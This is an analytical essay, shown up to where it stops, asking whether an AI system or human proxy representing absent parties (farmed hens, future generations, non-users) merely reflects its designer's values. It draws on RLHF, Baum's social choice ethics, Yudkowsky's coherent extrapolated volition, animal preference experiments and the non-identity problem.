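# Does representing absent parties by proxy import the designer's own values?

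## Absent parties, proxies and the people who design them

An *absent party* is any being affected by a decision who cannot take part in it, or whose preferences are missing from the data behind it. A *proxy* is any person, office, model or number that stands in for an absent party. Parents speak for infants, for example, and a court may appoint a relative to decide for a patient in a coma. The same need arises on a much larger scale in public policy and artificial intelligence (AI). Today's voters set carbon limits for people who do not yet exist, and engineers train AI systems on the preferences of some people when the results affect many others. Somebody has to set up the proxy, and critics object that it then reflects that person's values.

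### A farm manager that learns what people want

An AI system on an egg farm shows how parties get left out. In *Poultry Farm Intelligence*, Panagi, Karatsiolis and colleagues (2025) describe a system they installed in a cage-free house with about 750 hens on a commercial farm in Cyprus. Cameras and microphones monitor the flock. Forecasting models predict egg output and feed use up to ten days ahead, and the software divides the daily cost of feed by the predicted number of eggs to get a cost per egg. It also advises the farmer on request, including on when to cull the flock as laying declines.

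In Cyprus the farmer still decides. An overview from the University of Georgia (2026) describes a further stage, closed-loop control, in which software reads the sensors and adjusts the poultry house automatically, but it lists farm-scale validation among what is still lacking. Monitoring alone is already a large business. According to Inc. Russia, the American company Calyx tracks about 165 million birds a year, using cameras to estimate their weight before slaughter. Its main customers are integrators, the firms that coordinate growers, feed suppliers and processing plants.

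Suppose a farm goes beyond the Cypriot system and lets the software learn its aims as well. Each week the owner marks the better of two plans for the house. Customers rate the eggs and choose between cartons. The software uses these choices to work out what a good week looks like, then sets the temperature, lighting, feed and date of slaughter.

The hens, which bear most of the consequences, are absent. So are the neighbours who live downwind and buy their eggs elsewhere, and the people who will draw water from under the farm in fifty years. Some customers may care about all of them and pay extra for a welfare label, but then the hens count only as much as those customers care about them.

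Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, considered a very similar case. Baum wrote that robots that learn their values only from humans could perpetuate the violence of factory farming, and could make it worse if the callousness of management replaces the empathy of farmhands. Robots that also learned from the livestock might find ways to treat the animals better, but they might produce less food or, in the extreme case, conclude that the animals should go free. The choice of whose preferences the robots learn could therefore greatly affect what they do.

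### How preferences become a system's aims

The best-known method for training an AI system on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe, which starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. People see two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many of these choices to score any answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

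The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way of modelling paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, by minimising a sum with one term for each comparison. An absent party such as a hen makes no comparisons, so she adds no term to the sum. Her comfort can raise a plan's score only if the people who did the comparing tended to pick plans that were good for hens.

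Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and that many applications also collect choices from their users. Developers now also use AI models for part of the judging, and RLHF has become one stage in a longer training process. Using an AI judge changes who makes the comparison, but the hen is still left out unless somebody has told the judge to consider her.

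*Social choice theory*, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, has terms for this gap. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) distinguishes the stakeholder population, which is everyone a system will affect, from the smaller group that developers query. Developers had recruited that smaller group through online labour markets such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. The paper suggests choosing a representative sample instead, or letting stakeholders vote for their representatives.

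That would help non-users, who leave no preference data only because nobody asks them to compare responses, but it cannot reach people who do not exist yet. The signals that developers collect also contain little information about the future. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that current training relies on conversational ratings, pairwise comparisons and other measures of immediate satisfaction. The paper focuses on the long-term welfare of present users and their societies, but measures too short-term to capture that will also miss the welfare of later generations.

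Animals exist now and clearly have preferences, but they cannot read two plans and choose one. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), which studies how later training erodes a model's concern for animals, notes that even marginalised people struggle to be represented in data built from such choices, and calls non-human interests "effectively invisible" there. Tse, Moret, Ziesche and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, make the same complaint about AI alignment proposals in general, which aim at human intentions, preferences or values.

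### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Any procedure that builds one decision out of many views has to settle three matters, which Baum calls standing, measurement and aggregation.

*Standing* means being included among those whose views or interests count. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns from its occupants how fast to go. The occupants have standing and no one else on the planet does, although how engineers program such a car can change its energy use per mile by 13%, according to a study Baum cites.

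*Measurement* is the method for finding out the views or interests of those with standing. An environmentalist who likes to drive fast will seem to want speed if her car records her driving, but to want to save energy if it gives her a questionnaire. Either result is arguably her true view.

*Aggregation* is the rule that combines many views or interests into one decision. Back on the egg farm, say that the owner, the vet and the shopkeeper who sells the eggs must decide what to do with an ageing flock, and that they rank the options like this:

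| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Replace the flock | Keep it another season | Give the hens away |
| Vet | Keep it another season | Give the hens away | Replace the flock |
| Shopkeeper | Give the hens away | Replace the flock | Keep it another season |

Two of the three prefer replacing to keeping, two prefer keeping to giving away, and two prefer giving away to replacing. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox after the eighteenth-century theorist who described it. If the group votes on replacing against keeping, and then puts the winner up against giving away, the hens go to new homes. If it starts with keeping against giving away, and then puts the winner up against replacing, the flock gets replaced. The group could avoid this by asking how strongly each person feels, but it would then need a way to compare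 the strength of different people's feelings.

### Advocates, trustees and weights

Surveys, observation and brain scans fail for beings who do not exist yet, and their results are hard to interpret for animals. According to Baum, that leaves measurement by proxy, in which an available being tries to describe the views an unavailable one would have. On the farm, a proxy for the hens could take three forms.

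An *advocate* argues for an absent party but does not decide. The farm might pay a vet to read each weekly plan and write down what is wrong with it for the hens. The owner must read the note but may ignore it.

A *trustee* holds decision power, such as a vote or a veto, for an absent party. The same vet becomes a trustee if no plan can take effect without her signature, or if she votes on behalf of the flock as a member of the farm's board.

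A *weight* is a number that sets how much an absent party's interests count relative to those of others. Suppose the software rates each plan by adding its weekly profit in euros to its score on a hen-welfare index multiplied by a weight, w. Plan A earns 100 euros more than plan B, and plan B scores 40 points higher on welfare. The plans tie when 40w equals 100, so plan A rates higher if w is below 2.5 and plan B rates higher if w is above it. At w = 0, the hens' welfare doesn't affect the rating. Nobody needs to argue on the hens' behalf once w is set, but people had to choose w and build the index.

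These forms can combine. A trustee might set w, and a language model might write the objections in place of the vet. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) allow for both representatives and weights in a scheme for collective control of AI. They count everyone affected as a stakeholder, suggest that advocacy organisations or regulators might represent the wider public where technical expertise is necessary, and add that the weights of different groups may need adjusting at each stage of development. They observe that a few decision-makers currently make most of the consequential design choices.

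The *designer* is whoever decides that there is a proxy, who or what it is, what standard it follows and how much it counts. On the farm this could be the owner, the software company, a certification scheme or the legislature, and quite possibly several at once. The designer and the proxy may be different people. If a legislature creates the post of hen trustee and a vet fills it, the legislature is the designer and the vet is the proxy.

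### Four decisions

A designer has to decide whether to include the absent party, who or what should represent it, what standard that proxy should follow, and how much weight the proxy's input should get. The first decision concerns standing, the second and third concern measurement, and the fourth concerns aggregation. As Baum points out, the designer has to make these decisions before the procedure can start.

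A party can appear in a system's data without being included. When Panagi and colleagues added sound and video features from hens in Cyprus to the version of their egg forecast that they eventually adopted, its average error fell from 0.04 to 0.01. Their system also aims to protect the flock's welfare, but another farm could use the same recordings only to predict eggs. The hens would then be in its data as something to forecast from, like the weather.

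The designer might choose a vet, an animal charity or a piece of software to represent the hens. Panagi and colleagues built something close to the software option. They judged expert labels of the hens' emotional states unreliable and hard to transfer between farms, so they instead trained a neural network on 75,000 sound clips, collected over 50 days, to learn what the house usually sounds like and flag departures from it. The flagged sounds mostly resembled the noise of panic or stress, and they matched known triggers such as predator attacks, so the detector does seem to catch acute fright. It would presumably miss chronic misery, because it treats whatever is usual in this house as normal, including the sound of a flock that is always slightly too hot or too crowded.

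The standard sets the proxy's aim. During an outbreak of bird flu, hens would probably still go out into a field if they could, but a vet would keep them in. A proxy who lets them out is following *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the represented party would have chosen. A proxy who keeps them in is following *best interests*, which means choosing what is best for that party, whatever it would have chosen. Standards also differ in how specific they are. Anima International's *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to* places the possible meanings of an AI "aligned to animal welfare" on a spectrum from broad values to specific actions, and gives "not speciesist" and "wants to end factory farming" as examples of what people may have in mind. A designer who says only that the farm's software should care about hens has not yet specified where on that spectrum its standard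 falls.

In practice, somebody writes the standard down. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a language model on 3,000 synthetic documents meant to instil compassion for animals, and they also developed the 26-question test that measures it. The model scored 77% on the test, against 40% for models trained by the more usual method of instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good answers.

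Force includes whether a proxy can issue a note or a veto, and how large w is. Settings that look purely technical can also affect it. Panagi and colleagues cite European guidance that heat stress begins to affect production above 30°C, but after consulting experts and considering the Cypriot climate, they set the heat alert at 35°C. Between those two temperatures no heat alert goes out, and above 35°C the farmer gets a message and decides what to do. Force can also fade. The advantage that Brazilek and Tidmarsh had given their model disappeared after further instruction tuning on 5,000 examples unrelated to animals.

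## The objection, premise by premise

A hen has no say in any of the four decisions behind her proxy. Critics of proxies start from there. With each step written out, their objection runs like this:

1. An absent party cannot appoint, instruct or correct its proxy.
2. So the designer settles who speaks for it, by what standard and with what force.
3. Facts alone do not settle these choices.
4. Different defensible choices give different outcomes.
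5. So the outcome depends on the designer's values.
6. An outcome that depends on the designer's values is the designer's will under another name.
7. So decision-makers should leave absent parties out.

On the egg farm, the hens did not choose the vet who speaks for them and cannot dismiss her. The owner chooses her, sets her goals and decides whether she writes notes or holds a veto. Another owner might have chosen someone else, and the hens would have lived differently. A critic concludes that the vet's notes are really the owner's opinions, and that it would be more honest to run the farm without them.

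Steps 1 to 5 are mostly descriptive and hold up fairly well. Most of the problems are in step 6, which turns the description into an accusation. Step 7 also depends on a comparison missing from the list, because dropping the hens' proxy helps only if the farm would be less shaped by the owner without it.

### Self-appointed spokesmen

Hartwich (2009), in *The rights of the future?*, made the political version of the case against the World Future Council, an organisation that claims to speak for future generations and wanted international criminal law to punish crimes against them. Its councillors included the Indian activist Vandana Shiva, the Australian environmentalist Tim Flannery and the mayor of Hiroshima.

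Hartwich objected that people who do not exist have no voice, preferences or desires, so their "rights" can only be a fiction that living people administer. Somebody alive has to act as caretaker, and the outcome depends heavily on who it is. Shiva or Flannery would try to limit energy use and preserve biodiversity, while an economist in the same role might pursue wealth and productivity. Hartwich thought it didn't matter which of them was correct, since the caretaker's outlook would shape the answer either way.

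Anyone who hires an agent runs some risk of this. An estate agent may care more about a quick sale than a good price. But the seller chose the agent and can fire her, whereas future people can do neither and may never meet those who claimed to represent them. (The philosopher Anja Karnein has developed this difficulty into an argument about representation itself.)

So far this is a good statement of steps 1 to 5. Hartwich then goes further, arguing that self-appointed spokesmen cannot prove they serve anyone but themselves and are only trying to add legitimacy to agendas they were already pursuing. He attributes the voice of the future to "a ventriloquist of the present".

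Hartwich can't conclude that an advocate is a ventriloquist just because her own agenda matches what she says future people would want. Someone who believes that pollution will hurt people in 2150 will campaign against it in her own name, and will also say that those people would want less of it, because the same belief leads to both. Hartwich would have to show that she would say the same thing even if she learned that the pollution was harmless to them. He also sometimes speaks for future people himself. He favours leaving later generations a free and prosperous society, and ends by predicting that they will thank us for it.

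### Why designers cannot abstain

Baum argued for steps 2 to 5 in more detail, with a focus on AI systems that follow the views of society as a whole. According to Baum, society has many overall views rather than one, because each way of settling standing, measurement and aggregation produces its own. The designer has to pick among them, although designers may like this approach because it seems to keep their own views out.

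Even among humans, it isn't obvious who should have standing. A designer might exclude violent psychopaths, who could train a self-driving car to drive dangerously, but would then have to decide who counts as one, and ideas of madness have changed a great deal. Elections routinely exclude children. But about a quarter of people are under 15, and younger people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, so a chatbot that learned only from adults might pick up different attitudes. Medical and demographic facts are relevant to both choices, but the designer can't determine from them alone how competent someone must be to deserve a say.

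Measurement can change the answer even more. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, which found rates from −6% to infinity. Some of the spread came from what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much of it appeared to come from how researchers measured it. At a yearly rate r, a harm H that occurs t years from now counts today as

H / (1 + r)^t.

Suppose the egg farm pollutes the groundwater, and the people who draw on it in fifty years suffer 100 euros' worth of harm. At a discount rate of −6%, that harm counts as about 2,200 euros today, and at an infinite rate it counts as nothing. Step 4 is about defensible choices, and few people would defend either extreme as a policy. But even rates of 1% and 5%, which look close together, give about 61 and 9 euros.

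A designer might try to avoid such inconsistencies by working out what people would want after long reflection. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's views, and gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out. The designer would also have to choose between solitary reflection and group discussion, and decide how long either should last.

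Somebody then has to combine the results. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, so each message in effect counted as a vote, and a vocal minority taught it to be obscene. One vote per individual might have worked better for Tay, but on the Cypriot farm it would give about 750 hens a permanent majority over the farmer. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes aggregation as value-laden because different methods may benefit different stakeholders.

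Such choices arise even in schemes meant to put the public in charge. Bachmann and colleagues do not count the company that controls an AI system among the system's stakeholders. That may well be sensible, but another designer could reasonably include the company's staff, which might change the result.

Baum uses these difficulties against two common reasons for basing an AI's ethics on society's views. One, the procedural reason, is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so designers should not impose their own ethics. Yudkowsky (2004) makes a similar point in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, writing that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". The paper proposes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which a very advanced AI would do what people would want in common if they knew more and had thought longer. Baum replies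 that giving everyone a say leaves open who counts as "everyone", and how to find out and combine what they think. Designers have to impose their own views on those questions.

The other reason is that some designers would rather not do ethics at all, and hope to pass the job to society or to the AI. Baum thinks this fails outright, because the choices they hope to avoid determine how the AI does the job. Democracies have the same problem. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. A designer could hold a vote on who gets to vote, but would first have to decide who votes in that one, and the same difficulty arises for any procedure for choosing procedures. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds that deriving the design from society's overall values would be circular, since the design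 determines what those values are.

People also defend social choice by arguing that crowds give better answers than individuals. They may be right, but as Baum points out, judging which answers are better requires a prior standard, and somebody has to choose it.

Baum writes that "at most" social choice reduces the extent to which designers impose their own views. This concession matters for step 6, because if designers can impose more or less, the fact that they always impose something doesn't show that every proxy is a puppet. Baum doesn't take step 7 either, and warns that an AI that gives standing only to the present generation could deliver an "extreme intergenerational injustice". Baum recommends focusing on the choices themselves and justifying each one separately.

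### Dependence, bias and substitution

Step 5 needs a small correction. Baum shows that the outcome depends on the designer's choices, but people do not always choose by their values; they also copy a default, run out of time or toss a coin. Yudkowsky joked about rolling thirteen dice to set the random numbers in an AI program, then auctioning them as the dice that decided the fate of humanity. He also noted that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could have a huge effect, but nobody would call the result the bird's will.

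Critics who make the accusation in step 6 tend to confuse three things. *Dependence* means the outcome would have been different if the designer had chosen differently. *Bias* means the proxy systematically favours the designer's interests or opinions. *Substitution* means the proxy reports its own or its designer's preference instead of the absent party's.

Dependence can occur without the other two. Suppose the owner of the egg farm tosses a coin to choose between two equally good vets. The chosen vet happens to know more about lungs than feet, so this year's budget goes on ventilation instead of better perches. The outcome for the hens depended on the coin and on the owner's decision to toss it, but it isn't biased towards anything the owner wants.

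As an example of bias, suppose an egg company writes the hen-welfare index. It includes death rates and feather condition, on which the company does well, and leaves out space per hen, which is expensive. A conscientious vet then scores the flock. Her scores rise and fall with the condition of the hens, but the index consistently makes the company's way of farming look better than it is. Baum lists cruder ways to get a similar result, such as giving standing only to one's allies, asking loaded questions and drawing voting districts to suit oneself. Bias need not be deliberate, since the company may honestly have thought that space was unimportant.

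As an example of substitution, suppose a trustee for the hens can't stand noise. The hens are quieter in dim light, so every week he votes to keep the lamps low and records this as the flock's preference. When the farm gives the hens a choice between a bright room and a dim one, they crowd into the bright one, but he still votes for dim light.

Let R(d, h) be what a proxy recommends when its designer has values d and the hens are in condition h. The proxy depends on those values if R(d₁, h) differs from R(d₂, h) for at least one pair of designers and one condition of the hens. If the proxy simply expresses its designer's will, then R(d, h) is whatever the designer would like best, for every h. Social choice theorists would call that dictatorial, a term that Bachmann and colleagues illustrate with a rule that always returns voter 1's favourite option. Step 6 infers dictatorship from dependence,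 which is invalid because two designers' proxies might disagree in one case out of a hundred and follow the condition of the hens in the other 99.

Researchers have recently argued over a real case in which the results clearly depended on the analysts' choices but were not clearly biased. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The researchers had first stated whether they wanted tougher or more relaxed immigration laws. Like the designer of a proxy, each team had to choose a method that the facts did not dictate, although the teams weren't representing anyone. They estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

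Borjas and Breznau reported that the teams' results also tended to match their politics. Teams in favour of immigration tended to find more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes than teams against it. Combinations of five research design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. The raw difference was small, with average estimates of 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for the anti-immigration ones. It became large and statistically significant once Borjas and Breznau adjusted for other features of the teams, above all their academic disciplines.

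In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) objected to how Borjas and Breznau coded those disciplines. The coding effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results went against the pattern, and when Auspurg and Brüderl corrected it, the effect was no longer significant. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, quotes their finding that the effect was also statistically indistinguishable from zero in 81 of the 84 models they tried. Borjas and Breznau replied that nothing in the comment warranted a correction. The effect seems too sensitive to the coding of four teams to count as established, although the teams' choices of method clearly affected their results. So showing that two designers would get different answers does not by itself show that either answer is biased.

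The critic could reply that dependence is bad enough. If a coin toss between two vets decides the quality of the hens' air, their lives depend on something that has nothing to do with them, and they never gave the owner the right to toss the coin. This is a fair complaint about unaccountable power, but it differs from Hartwich's, because an owner can have that power over the hens without attributing views to them that they don't hold.

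### Whether some choices impose less

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia article that Yudkowsky edited with others, answers an objection very close to step 6. The objection is that whoever picks the method for combining people's wishes is really deciding what the AI will do, so any claim to a higher justice is "nothing but sophistry". The article replies with the example of someone who takes this seriously, reasons that all his options are equally selfish, and declares himself God-Emperor of the Universe. In the article's view, he is being a jerk, and he could have done something less jerkish. The useful question for a designer is which option is least jerkish.

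In one of the article's examples, a designer who thinks volcano lairs are neat has the AI give one to everybody. This is inconsiderate to people who don't want one, though it isn't selfish. Offering lairs only to people who want them would impose less, and one can see that without sharing the designer's taste. Both policies still depend on the designer. Yudkowsky had already accepted this in 2004, when he wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". But he rejects the inference that the options are therefore equally self-serving.

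The same goes for the egg farm. The owner could write the hens' notes himself, or he could hire a vet, let her examine the birds whenever she likes and pay her the same whatever she writes. He makes the choice in both cases, but the hens' condition is much more likely to affect the notes if he hires the vet.

Yudkowsky also suggested a way to find principles that people with opposed aims could share. Anyone who gives advice on what a powerful AI should do must delete their own name from it. Dennis, who thinks he should own the world, then can't ask for it. In another example, programmers who belong to al-Qaeda imagine advising an atheist American who is building the same kind of AI. They can't usefully tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't. They have to look for advice general enough to rescue someone from errors he cannot see, and then follow it themselves in case they have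 made such errors too. Yudkowsky thought they would advise him to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, since they could not get him to include only Islam.

The Arbital article compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to find out. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because the electron's mass doesn't depend on the method used to measure it, whereas in Baum's account the method partly determines what society's view is.

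Deleting names from a rule also doesn't prevent it from favouring the person who proposes it. A comment below the Arbital article lists several rival ways to weigh people's wishes. Alice would give equal weight to everyone now living, Bob to every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, and Dennis, who is old-fashioned, to every human who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, would give weight to the people who would have existed in future generations. Carol, who is rich, would weigh people by their current influence in the world, which favours her without naming her.

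The commenter doubts that any of these rules is beyond dispute. CEV covers only living humans, which is one of the disputed choices. Yudkowsky's reply counters the claim that all procedures are equally self-serving, but a designer still has several reasonable procedures and no neutral way to choose among them.

### Two designers and one flock

Yudkowsky did not know whether careful AI projects with opposing beliefs would have anything left to fight over. For a smaller, easier version of the question, suppose two people each independently design a proxy for the same hens. One is an egg producer who wants cheap eggs and thinks hens matter only because customers care about them. The other is an abolitionist who thinks nobody should farm hens at all.

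The producer hires a poultry vet. He tells her to follow the hens' best interests and to treat a painless death as no harm to them. The abolitionist hires a scientist who studies animal behaviour. She tells him to follow substituted judgment and to assume that the hens would choose to go on living. Both proxies are advocates, and both can examine the birds and use the farm's cameras and microphones. They comment on four proposals:

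| Proposal | Producer's proxy | Abolitionist's proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the fans, which are letting ammonia build up | For | For |
| Treat the house for mites | For | For |
| Let the hens into the field during a bird flu outbreak | Against | For |
| Slaughter the flock when laying declines | No objection | Against |

Both proxies give the same advice about the fans and the mites, so the differences between their designers don't explain that advice. If the repairs cost more than they will ever earn back, the producer's proxy is recommending repairs the producer would rather not pay for. The abolitionist's proxy is helping to improve a farm she wants closed. Both proxies seem to be responding to the hens. The farm could test this by repairing the fans and seeing whether both proxies stop reporting problems with the air.

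On bird flu, the recommendation does depend on the designer, because the vet follows best interests and the scientist follows substituted judgment. Bias towards the abolitionist is harder to see here, since she gains nothing from a sick flock. Bias seems more likely on slaughter. The producer told his proxy that a painless death does no harm, which suits someone who sends hens to slaughter, and the abolitionist's instructions suit her politics just as well. Either of them might still be right about death, but in both cases the instruction settles the answer before the proxy examines any hens.

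The comparison can also show how much the choice between these two designers could matter. If their proxies reviewed 50 weekly plans and agreed on 45, swapping one designer for the other could change the advice on at most five. The other 45 recommendations could still be wrong, and a third designer's proxy might have disagreed with them.

The producer and the abolitionist may still share a bias. Suppose the lamps in the house flicker too fast for people to notice but slowly enough to bother a hen. Both designers think the light looks fine, neither asks for a measurement, and both proxies approve the lamps. Both proxies might also rely on a sound detector like the one in Cyprus, and so miss crowding that has been there all along. Both designers may also assume that a proxy should judge the flock by its average, which would hide the misery of a few bullied hens.

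In these cases the proxies agree because their designers have the same senses, equipment or assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence about the hens. More designers would help if they had different backgrounds and used different instruments. But they would all be human, so a blind spot common to humans could remain no matter how many the farm consulted.

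## What can be known about an absent party's interests

According to step 1 of the objection, no absent party can appoint, instruct or correct a proxy. But absent parties differ a great deal in what they can do and in how much evidence a designer can gather about them. It is easy to detect when a proxy ignores plentiful evidence, but when there is little, the designer has to supply whatever is missing, and step 3, that facts alone do not settle the choices, becomes a much more serious problem.

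### People who can answer, and people who once could

Non-users are the group whose interests are easiest to learn. The owner of the egg farm can ask the neighbours downwind about the smell. The neighbours can also elect a spokesman and remove him if he does the job badly. Step 1 is therefore false of them, or at least becomes false once somebody asks them.

Absent parties' answers may still be weaker evidence of their interests than they seem. Survey researchers have reported since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this finding to AI training. The paper suggests checking whether a person's answers are consistent. If a neighbour prefers quieter fans on Monday and cleaner air on Thursday, and nothing has happened in between, whoever sets the fans is mostly following his own view of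 what matters.

People who have lost the capacity to make decisions, for instance through dementia, could once appoint and instruct a proxy, and many countries let them do so in a legal document. What they can no longer do is correct the proxy. Those who never signed anything still leave letters, habits, religious commitments and friends who remember what they said. (How accurately relatives use this record is a separate, empirical question.)

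A person's recorded wishes cover only what they thought about, and they can go out of date. Suppose a woman wrote at sixty that she would hate to live in an institution. At eighty she has dementia and lives in one, and she seems to enjoy the garden and the singing. Her proxy has good evidence of both what she wanted then and what she likes now, but searching her papers for more won't settle which should count. Some people have never had decision-making capacity, so they leave no earlier wishes, and a proxy has only their present reactions to go on.

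### What animals will work for

A hen can't appoint or instruct a vet, but her behaviour can show that the vet is wrong about her interests. In a preference test, researchers let an animal choose between options and record which one it picks more often or stays with longer. The results depend on the animal's state. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* (Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which hens normally chose a cage with litter on the floor and no food over a cage with a wire floor and food, but hens that had gone without food chose the cage with the wire floor.

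A single choice also shows only which option an animal prefers, not by how much. In *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025) combined many two-way choices into a scale, much as a reward model turns comparisons into scores. Six macaques and eleven mice supplied some of the choices by drinking from one bottle or another. So animals can make the kind of comparison that RLHF collects from people, if they have suitable apparatus. The researchers warn that when individuals disagree, the combined ranking may not reflect the population's preferences.

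Consumer-demand tests measure the strength of a preference by making the animal work for what it wants, usually by pressing a lever or pushing a weighted door. Researchers then increase the work required. If the animal keeps working, its demand is *inelastic*, like people's demand for basic foods. If it soon gives up, its demand is *elastic*, and the thing is more of a luxury.

To find out how much cows care about going outside, von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues (2017), in *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed*, trained 22 cows to push open a weighted gate. The weight started at 7 kg and rose by 7 kg a day until a cow stopped opening the gate. In one phase the gate led to fresh feed soon after milking, when cows are keenest to eat. In the other it led to a pasture, and the cows could eat the same feed indoors without pushing the gate, so hunger gave them no reason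 to leave. The heaviest weight the cows pushed averaged 36.9 kg for feed and 31.2 kg for pasture, but the difference was not statistically significant. They pushed harder for pasture in the evening (29.3 kg) than in the morning (23.6 kg).

The experiment used so few cows that it could easily have missed a modest preference for feed, so its title slightly overstates the result. But the researchers had predicted that the cows would work less hard for pasture than for feed, and they found no such difference. If they had designed a proxy for cows beforehand, it would probably have undervalued pasture, and the experiment would have given them a reason to change it. This kind of correction only happens if people run the experiment and act on the result. The method can also show that animals want something less than they want food. In *Broiler Chicks' Motivation for Different Wood Beddings and Amounts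 of Soiling*, chicks pushed 30% of their body weight on average to reach feed, but only 22% or 23% to reach any of four beddings.

Researchers still decide what to offer and how hard the animals can be made to work for it. In *Pekin ducks are motivated to lay in their preferred nest substrate*, Barrett, Maloney and Blache (2023) let ducks choose between nests of sawdust, hemp and artificial turf, and the ducks preferred sawdust. They then put weights on the door to the sawdust nest and left the door to the turf nest free. Six of the twelve ducks kept pushing until the door carried 120% of their body weight, where the researchers stopped for the birds' safety. Four gave up earlier and laid their eggs on the floor. The other two used the turf nest even when the sawdust door had no weight on it. A proxy for the flock would have to decide how much the preference of the six most persistent ducks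 should count, and could not tell from this experiment whether any of the ducks wanted something it didn't offer, such as a pond.

An animal may also work for things that are bad for it. Kahnau and colleagues point out that many animals like alcohol despite its effects on their health. A proxy can't go only by what keeps an animal alive, either. Kahnau and colleagues cite a caged migratory bird, which has all the food it needs but may suffer because it can't migrate.

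Some questions are beyond any such test. Researchers can test whether a hen will enter a pasture or a nest, but cannot offer her the option of never having existed. An Anima International article describes animal ethicists as ranging from divided to clueless on whether some farmed animals have lives worth living, and on how many hours of annoying pain are as bad as one minute of excruciating pain. Its author gives a 10% chance that hens in battery cages have lives that are good on balance.

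### People who depend on the decision

Future people provide no evidence of their interests, and they can object to what a proxy said for them only long after the decision has been made.

When the absent parties are future people, the decision may also determine who they are. A person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so if the parents had conceived a few months later, they would almost certainly have had a different child. Public policies change whom people meet and when they have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births since 1987. Most of those people would very likely not exist without the programme.

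This leads to the *non-identity problem*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Nonidentity Problem* describes one of his examples, in which a community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. But the policy also changes who gets born, so the people who live in the bad times would never have existed if the community had conserved. As long as their lives are worth living, depletion hasn't made any of them worse off. Most people still think depletion is wrong, but they need to explain what makes it wrong if it is worse for nobody.

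Some philosophers answer that what matters is how well off people are, whoever they turn out to be. The simplest version of this view adds up everyone's wellbeing, and it can favour an enormous population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one with very good lives. Others say that an act can wrong someone without leaving them worse off. A designer who tells a proxy to prevent harm to future people has to take a position on this, and information about those people cannot determine which position to take.

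### Whether future people have interests yet

Könczöl (2013) argues in *Future Generations and Deliberative Democracy* that the only thing anyone knows for sure about future people is that they don't exist yet. If everybody now alive decided not to have children, there would never be anyone to complain. Könczöl concludes that future people have no actual rights or interests at present, so it is hard to see how anyone could represent them.

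He proposes to represent the living instead. People care about their descendants, and about whether their communities, languages and values will survive. A nonvoting spokesperson could remind legislators of these interests. One attraction is that living people can appoint and correct this spokesperson, so step 1 would no longer apply.

*Intergenerational Justice* gives the standard answer to Könczöl's argument. Future people will have interests once they are alive, and what people do now can damage those interests, so they can count against an action before they exist. If someone buries a leaking drum of poison under a field where a school will stand in thirty years, the danger to the pupils doesn't depend on any of them having been born, and we can know the poison would harm them without knowing who they will be. Könczöl is right that their interests are conditional on somebody being born,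 but a proxy can say "if anyone lives here, they will need clean water", and someone very likely will live there.

Könczöl's alternative also has a drawback, because future people would count only as much as living people care about them, just as the hens on the egg farm count only as much as the customers care about them. Könczöl replies that members of a community who care nothing for its future must misunderstand what the community is. A spokesperson who relied on this reply would be telling living people what they ought to want.

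Floris (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that distant future people already have some rights as "expected persons", though weaker ones than the living have. A designer who accepted this would still need to decide how much weaker those rights are.

### Basic interests

A proxy may not need to know much. Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn, in *Why and How Should We Represent Future Generations in Policy Making?*, concede that nobody can predict future tastes. People who grow up in cities may not care about wilderness, for example, but they will still need food.

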